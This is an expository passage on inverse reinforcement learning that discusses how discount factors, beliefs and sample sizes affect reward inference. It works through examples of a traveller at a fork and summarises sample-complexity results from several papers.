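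They also chose the discount factor by cross-validation, fitting rewards to 80 per cent of the demonstrations and testing them on the rest. This worked almost as well as choosing it using the expert's action in every state.

Xu and colleagues explain the result with a two-part bound on the learner's loss. Lowering the discount factor reduces the error from overfitting a small data set but increases the error from short-sighted planning. The bound is too loose to predict the best discount factor. With rewards of up to 1 per step, the short-sightedness part of the bound is 90 for a learner that uses 0.9 instead of 0.99, although no policy can lose more than 100. The argument about overfitting also depends on holding fixed which action has the highest immediate reward in each state. That matters because, if any reward is allowed, every policy is optimal for some reward at any discount factor.

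These findings are compatible with Skalse and Abate's because Xu and colleagues measure how well the learner matches the expert's actions in the same environment. A learner with a discount factor of zero can copy a soft-optimal expert perfectly by using the log-policy reward. The discount factor that produces the best match therefore needn't be the expert's own, and using it to infer preferences could cause the same kind of error as in the hard road example.

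### Inferring beliefs as well as preferences

So far, the expert has known where each action leads. Suppose a traveller with λ = 1 and a discount factor of 0.9 values L and R at 2 each, but wrongly believes the right road is blocked 61 per cent of the time and that a blocked trip gives no reward. The traveller goes left 75 per cent of the time. A learner who assumes the traveller knows the roads will infer that L is worth 1.22 more than R. If the traveller then learns that the right road is always open, they will choose each road half the time, but the learner will expect no change.

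The 2026 survey by Rawat and Rust explains why an expert's choices alone can't determine both its beliefs and its preferences. With 10 states and 5 actions, the policy has 40 independent numbers, which are too few to determine even the 50 rewards. The expert's beliefs add 450 unknown transition probabilities, and the discount factor is also unknown.

Economists usually remove the unknown beliefs by assuming rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities. When researchers know the reward, they can infer the beliefs instead. Rawat and Rust describe a study of professional tennis by Anderson and colleagues (2025), who assumed that servers get a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 for losing it. With some restrictions on the form of the beliefs, they could infer how servers thought the direction of a serve affected their chance of winning. Yao and colleagues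 (2024) varied how far ahead the experts planned and showed that this variation can reveal both the rewards and the discount factors.

All of these methods add information beyond a single expert's choices. The tennis study is persuasive because almost everyone agrees on what a server wants. When people make choices about careers or health, an observer may be unsure of both their beliefs and their preferences.

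### How much can we still infer about people?

Armstrong and Mindermann show that behaviour can't reveal preferences without assumptions, but few people would take the anti-rational twin seriously. Biases that affect only some choices are a bigger practical problem. If someone is willing to pay a high price for chocolate, a learner that assumes people are broadly rational still can't tell how much of that price is due to an irrelevant number.

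Skalse and Abate's theorems cover the worst case, so a single bad reward is enough to break a guarantee. The theorems don't show how often a learner would make a large error with typical human rewards. Errors from a wrong discount factor should be largest where a big sacrifice now brings a big benefit later, as with education or saving. Skalse and Abate note that published estimates of how people discount the future vary widely. They conclude that researchers should use IRL cautiously for learning preferences and combine it with other data.

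A learner can also check whether a prediction depends on the doubtful assumption. On the hard road, discount factors of 0.9 and 0.95 imply efforts of −92 and −97. Going home is better under both values if the immediate payment offered is below 92, and taking the road is better under both if it is above 97. The learner needs a more precise discount factor only for offers between 92 and 97.

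## How many demonstrations does it take to estimate the reward?

With a finite number of demonstrations, the learner has only an estimate of the expert's policy, so it faces sampling error as well as ambiguity. Suppose a soft-optimal traveller with λ = 1 goes left at the fork on 750 of 1,000 trips. If only the goals give reward, the learner estimates that L is worth 1.22 more than R, with a standard error of about 0.08. After 100,000 trips, the standard error would fall to about 0.008. But if the traveller may also care about the roads, the difference between the goals could be anything, however many trips the learner sees.

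### Estimating the whole feasible set

A learner can avoid resolving the ambiguity by estimating the whole feasible reward set. It estimates the transitions and the expert's policy, then works out which rewards would be feasible if those estimates were exact.

Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, compare the estimated set with the true one using the Hausdorff distance. For each reward in either set, they measure the gap to the nearest reward in the other set, and the distance is the largest of these gaps. Suppose the reward at L is the only unknown, the true set runs from 0.5 to 1, and the estimated set runs from 0.4 to 1. The distance is 0.1, the gap between 0.4 and the nearest reward in the true set, 0.5. Because the distance counts gaps from both sets, a learner can't do well by returning every possible reward,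 or just one correct one.

Their learner doesn't have to wait for the expert to reach a state. It can choose any state, action and step, and it then sees one next state and one action by an optimal expert. Episodes last H steps and rewards lie between −1 and 1. With n states and k actions, getting within ε of the true set with probability 1 − δ takes, in the worst case, at least a constant times

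(H³nk/ε²) × (log(1/δ) + n) samples.

- **nk** appears because the learner must find out where every action leads from every state. An action that the expert avoids could otherwise turn out to be better than the expert's own.
- **H³** combines two effects. Transitions may differ at each of the H steps. An error in a transition probability is also multiplied by the value of the next state, which can be as large as H, and reducing an error by a factor of H takes H² times as many samples. If transitions are the same at every step, the learner can pool its samples and H³ becomes H².
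- **1/ε²** means that halving the error takes four times as many samples.
- **log(1/δ)** is the price of greater confidence, which is low.
- **The n in the brackets** appears because the estimate must work for all feasible rewards at once. The learner therefore needs the whole distribution over next states, and not just the average of one known value function.

The bound holds even if the learner already knows the expert's policy. Metelli and colleagues also prove that sampling every state, action and step equally often needs the same number of samples up to constants and logarithms, but the constants differ greatly. For 10 states, 5 actions, 12 steps and transitions that don't change over time, with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.01, the lower bound is about 6,000 samples and the guarantee for uniform sampling requires about 750 million. The results show how the number of samples needed grows with the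 size of the task, but they are a poor guide to how many a particular task needs.

The 2021 paper that proposed estimating the feasible set addressed an easier problem. It compared the sets only through a fixed pair of reference rewards, so its bound for uniform sampling, of order γ²nk/((1 − γ)⁴ε²), has no extra factor of n. Here ε bounds the error in Q. With discounting, 1/(1 − γ) replaces the episode length. It appears to the fourth power because errors in the reward also accumulate over the episode.

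### When the learner can't choose its samples freely

A robot usually can't jump to an arbitrary state. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) studies a learner that has to reach states by acting in the environment. Its algorithm, AceIRL, keeps a confidence set of feasible rewards and uses it to decide where to explore. According to Metelli and colleagues, AceIRL needs on the order of H⁵nk/ε² samples, again measured against reference rewards. Here ε bounds the loss from planning with the recovered reward. The higher power of H is unsurprising, because a reward error of ε at each step can lead to a loss proportional to Hε. Metelli and colleagues also note that AceIRL may return rewards outside any preset limits.

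Often the learner has to work with existing records and can't ask for more. Lazzati and colleagues assume two fixed data sets, one of the expert's trips and one of trips by someone who may explore more widely. Since these trips may not show where every road leads, the learner estimates an inner set of rewards that are certainly feasible and an outer set of rewards that are possibly feasible.

PIRLO allows for sampling error in both its inner and outer sets of rewards. With high probability, the inner set contains only feasible rewards and the outer set contains all of them. PIRLO needs more samples than IRLO, a simpler version without this guarantee. A designer can use the two sets to check a proposed reward. A reward in the inner set fits the expert, and one outside the outer set doesn't. If the reward is between the two, there isn't enough data to tell. A small data set leaves more rewards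 undecided, but any reward from the inner set still makes the expert exactly optimal.

### Assumptions that make the set fragile

Metelli and colleagues prove that a small error in the transitions changes the feasible set only slightly if rewards can take any values within the limits. They also show that this can fail under common assumptions about the reward, such as that it depends only on the state.

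Their example can be applied to the fork. Suppose the right road leads to L or R with equal probability, the left road leads to L 51 per cent of the time and to R otherwise, and an optimal traveller always goes left. If the reward depends only on the state, L must be worth at least as much as R. A learner who estimates the 51 per cent as 49 per cent will conclude that R must be worth at least as much as L. Rewards of 1 at L and −1 at R are in the true set, but the nearest rewards in the estimated set are 0 at both, so the sets are at least 1 apart. Even after 10,000 trips along the left road, 51 per cent is only two standard errors from 50 per cent.

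If the reward could also depend on the road, adding 0.02 for taking the left road would make the traveller's choice optimal again, and the two sets would be close. Assuming that the reward doesn't depend on the road removes ambiguity, but it also rules out such small adjustments, which compensate for sampling error. Metelli and colleagues find a similar jump when the reward must be the same at every step. If the expert's action must beat every other action by a minimum margin, the estimated set can even be empty.

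### Fast rates for a soft-optimal expert

For a soft-optimal expert, the learner can often try to estimate a single reward. In *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour assume that the learner knows the environment and λ, and has N complete demonstrations of fixed length. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d known features, and that any change to the weights would change the expert's behaviour. Under this last assumption, only one set of weights matches the expert's behaviour, so the only remaining error is sampling error.

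The learner chooses the weights that minimise a loss with two parts:

loss = best possible total under these weights − the demonstrations' average total under these weights

The first part includes the entropy bonus. Earlier work had shown that the excess loss, which is the loss of the chosen weights minus the minimum for unlimited data, falls as 1/√N. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that it falls as 1/N, so halving it takes twice as many demonstrations instead of four times as many. The squared error in the weights, scaled by the curvature of the loss, also falls as 1/N.

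The improvement comes from the shape of the loss, which is like a bowl:

1. The first part of the loss doesn't depend on the demonstrations, so sampling error affects only the second part, which is linear in the weights. The error tilts the bowl by an amount proportional to 1/√N.
2. The tilt moves the lowest point sideways by roughly the tilt divided by the curvature, which is again proportional to 1/√N.
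3. The bowl is flat at the bottom, so the height above the true minimum grows with the square of this shift, or 1/N.

Without using the curvature, we could bound the height only by the tilt times the width of the bowl, which gives 1/√N. We have to prove that the curvature doesn't change too quickly near the bottom. We also need enough demonstrations for the estimate to land near the bottom, and we need more of them if the bowl is nearly flat in some direction.

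If a traveller at a fork goes left with probability p, there is no discounting, and the only unknown is the difference in reward between the goals, the curvature is p(1 − p)/λ. With λ = 1 and 1,000 trips, the standard error of the difference is 0.07 if p is 75 per cent and 0.23 if p is 98 per cent. The expected excess loss is about 0.0005 in both cases, because when the traveller nearly always goes left, a larger error in the reward hardly changes the predicted behaviour.

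This changes if someone alters the payments. With p at 98 per cent, L is worth 3.89 more than R. If R's payment rises by 3.89, the traveller will choose each road half the time, and an error of 0.23 will move the prediction by about 6 percentage points, compared with less than half a point under the original payments.

When transitions are deterministic and the assumptions hold, the scaled squared error is proportional to λd/N. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that no method can beat this rate by more than logarithmic factors. Describing a task with 20 states and 5 actions by 3 features instead of 100 separate rewards could therefore cut the demonstrations needed by a factor of about 33. With random transitions the error can be larger, and the paper leaves open whether any practical algorithm achieves the best possible rate.

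### Rare actions

The formula for a soft-optimal expert's reward contains λ log π(a | s), which is very sensitive to errors in π(a | s) when that probability is small. Suppose λ = 1. If the expert takes an action 2 per cent of the time and the learner estimates 1 per cent, the inferred reward is too low by ln 2, or 0.69. If the true probability were 50 per cent, the same error of one percentage point would change the inferred reward by only 0.02.

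Such errors are common in small samples. In 100 visits to the state, the expert would take this action twice on average. There is a 27 per cent chance that it would do so only once and a 13 per cent chance that it never would, in which case the inferred reward is minus infinity. Reducing the standard error of the logarithm to 0.1 takes about 4,900 visits, compared with 100 for an action the expert takes half the time.

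This is a particular problem for exits, because the learner infers a state's value from how often the expert exits there. If staying in the task is worth 5 more than leaving and λ is 1, the expert exits on 0.7 per cent of visits, and about half of all samples of 100 visits would contain no exits. The value estimates are therefore least precise for the best states, and any error carries over to the estimated rewards of actions that lead to them.

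Weaker experts raise a similar difficulty. Poiani and colleagues calculate an upper limit on the loss from an action by dividing the weaker expert's known shortfall by how often that expert takes the action. If an apprentice at the fork falls short by at most 0.05 and goes right on 10 per cent of trips, going right loses at most 0.5. Estimating that frequency as 5 per cent would double the limit to 1. They prove that the number of samples needed has a lower bound containing the factor 1/π_min, where π_min is the smallest probability with which the weaker experts take their actions.

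### Environments that are too similar

Two environments can identify a soft-optimal expert's reward in theory but be nearly useless for estimating it in practice. The learner has to solve a system of linear equations for the value functions. Cao and colleagues note that a good estimate requires this system to be well conditioned, meaning that the ratio of its largest singular value to its second smallest is not too large. The ratio uses the second smallest because the smallest is always zero, due to the free constant in the reward.

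Of the two travellers between towns A and B, the patient one has a discount factor of 0.9 and the other 0.5, so solving their equations means dividing by the difference, 0.4. If the learner's estimate of how often the patient traveller stays in B is wrong by 1 per cent of its value, the inferred advantage of staying in A over leaving it is wrong by about 0.01.

If the second traveller's discount factor were 0.89, the learner would have to divide by 0.01. The same mistake would cause an error of 0.8, when the true advantage is 1. A typical error is still about 1 per cent after 20,000 visits to B, so collecting more data from such a similar pair would help only slowly, and finding a less patient traveller would work much better.

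### Choosing where to ask for the next demonstration

Villin and colleagues turn this idea into an algorithm for choosing among available environments. The curvature of the loss shows which parts of the reward each environment can reveal. The learner first tries all environments in turn, then repeatedly requests a demonstration in the environment with the most remaining information about the parts of the reward it has estimated least well.

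They prove that the worst loss across the available environments falls in proportion to 1/N, with a factor that depends on the number of identifiable reward weights. For a learner that takes turns among the environments, their analysis gives a factor that depends on the number of environments, and this factor is worse when many environments are redundant. Neither method removes the error from parts of the reward that no available environment reveals.

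In an experiment with 100 random mazes, choosing actively from the start needed 20 demonstrations to match the result of taking turns with 100. Active choice also helped when some training environments differed more than others. After 100 demonstrations, its worst loss over 1,000 unseen environments was 0.13, compared with 0.20 for taking turns. When the environments were about equally different from each other, the two methods did almost equally well. The warm-up, which the proof requires, usually made results slightly worse.

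The algorithm often chose mazes in which the expert couldn't reach any goal. The expert then wandered at random, which showed that the other squares all had the same reward. The environment-design method of Kleine Buening and colleagues would have avoided such mazes.

### Assuming that the reward is simple

If the reward may change at every step, the ambiguity is much larger. A 5-by-5 grid with 5 actions and 50 steps has 6,250 unknown rewards, and knowing the exact policy still leaves 1,250 degrees of freedom. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* reduces this ambiguity with one of two assumptions.

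The first is sparsity, meaning that the reward rarely changes. The algorithm works backwards from the last step, finding the longest stretch that a constant reward can explain, then repeats on the remaining steps. The paper proves that this finds the smallest number of changes in polynomial time.

The second assumption is that the rewards at all steps are weighted sums of the same few unknown features. A matrix with one column of rewards per step therefore has low rank. Minimising the rank is hard, so the method minimises the sum of the matrix's singular values instead.

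With a finite sample, the method accepts any reward that fits the estimated log-probabilities within a tolerance. The paper tests the first assumption on the 5-by-5 grid with a reward that changes five times. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with the true stretches, and a score of about 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Demonstrations | Changes found (true number 5) | Agreement with the true stretches |
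|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 1.1 | 0.39 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.5 | 0.73 |
| 4,000,000 | 4.8 | 0.97 |
| 8,000,000 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Millions of demonstrations is a lot for 25 squares, but the learner estimates a separate policy for every square at every step. If 200,000 trips are evenly spread, they give only about 8,000 visits to each square at each step. The tolerance for an action the expert takes a fifth of the time is then about 0.14, large enough to hide many of the changes. The assumption picks out one reward among many that fit, but the paper doesn't prove that the assumption reduces the number of demonstrations needed. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's bound, in which the error grows with the number of known features, is a stronger argument for needing fewer demonstrations.

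A second experiment gives some idea of how a false assumption can affect the results. The reward depended on two places, home and water, whose importance drifted over time. Each method learned a reward from the expert's exact policy, then used that reward to plan in two altered grids. The scores measure how well the resulting policies predicted the expert's behaviour in those grids, and values closer to zero are better.

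| Policy used in the new grid | Grid with added walls | Grid with sticky squares |
|---|---|---|
| Planned with the true reward | −1.250 | −1.222 |
| Planned with the low-rank reward | −1.252 | −1.244 |
| The expert's old policy, unchanged | −1.285 | −1.302 |
| Planned with a reward that can't change over time | −1.324 | −1.328 |

The last method used the true features but wrongly treated their importance as constant, and it did worse than reusing the old policy. Since it started from the exact policy, more demonstrations would not have helped.

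That assumption conflicts with the expert's behaviour, so a careful learner could notice the poor fit. But the rule of choosing the fewest changes always returns an answer, because some time-varying reward always fits the behaviour. With limited data, a reward that drifts slightly at every step could look like one with a few sudden jumps.

A learner can also fit the demonstrations perfectly with a false assumption about features, such as that the scenery traveller cares only about the goals. After 100,000 trips, the learner's estimate of the difference between the goals would be wrong, yet its standard error would be only 0.008.
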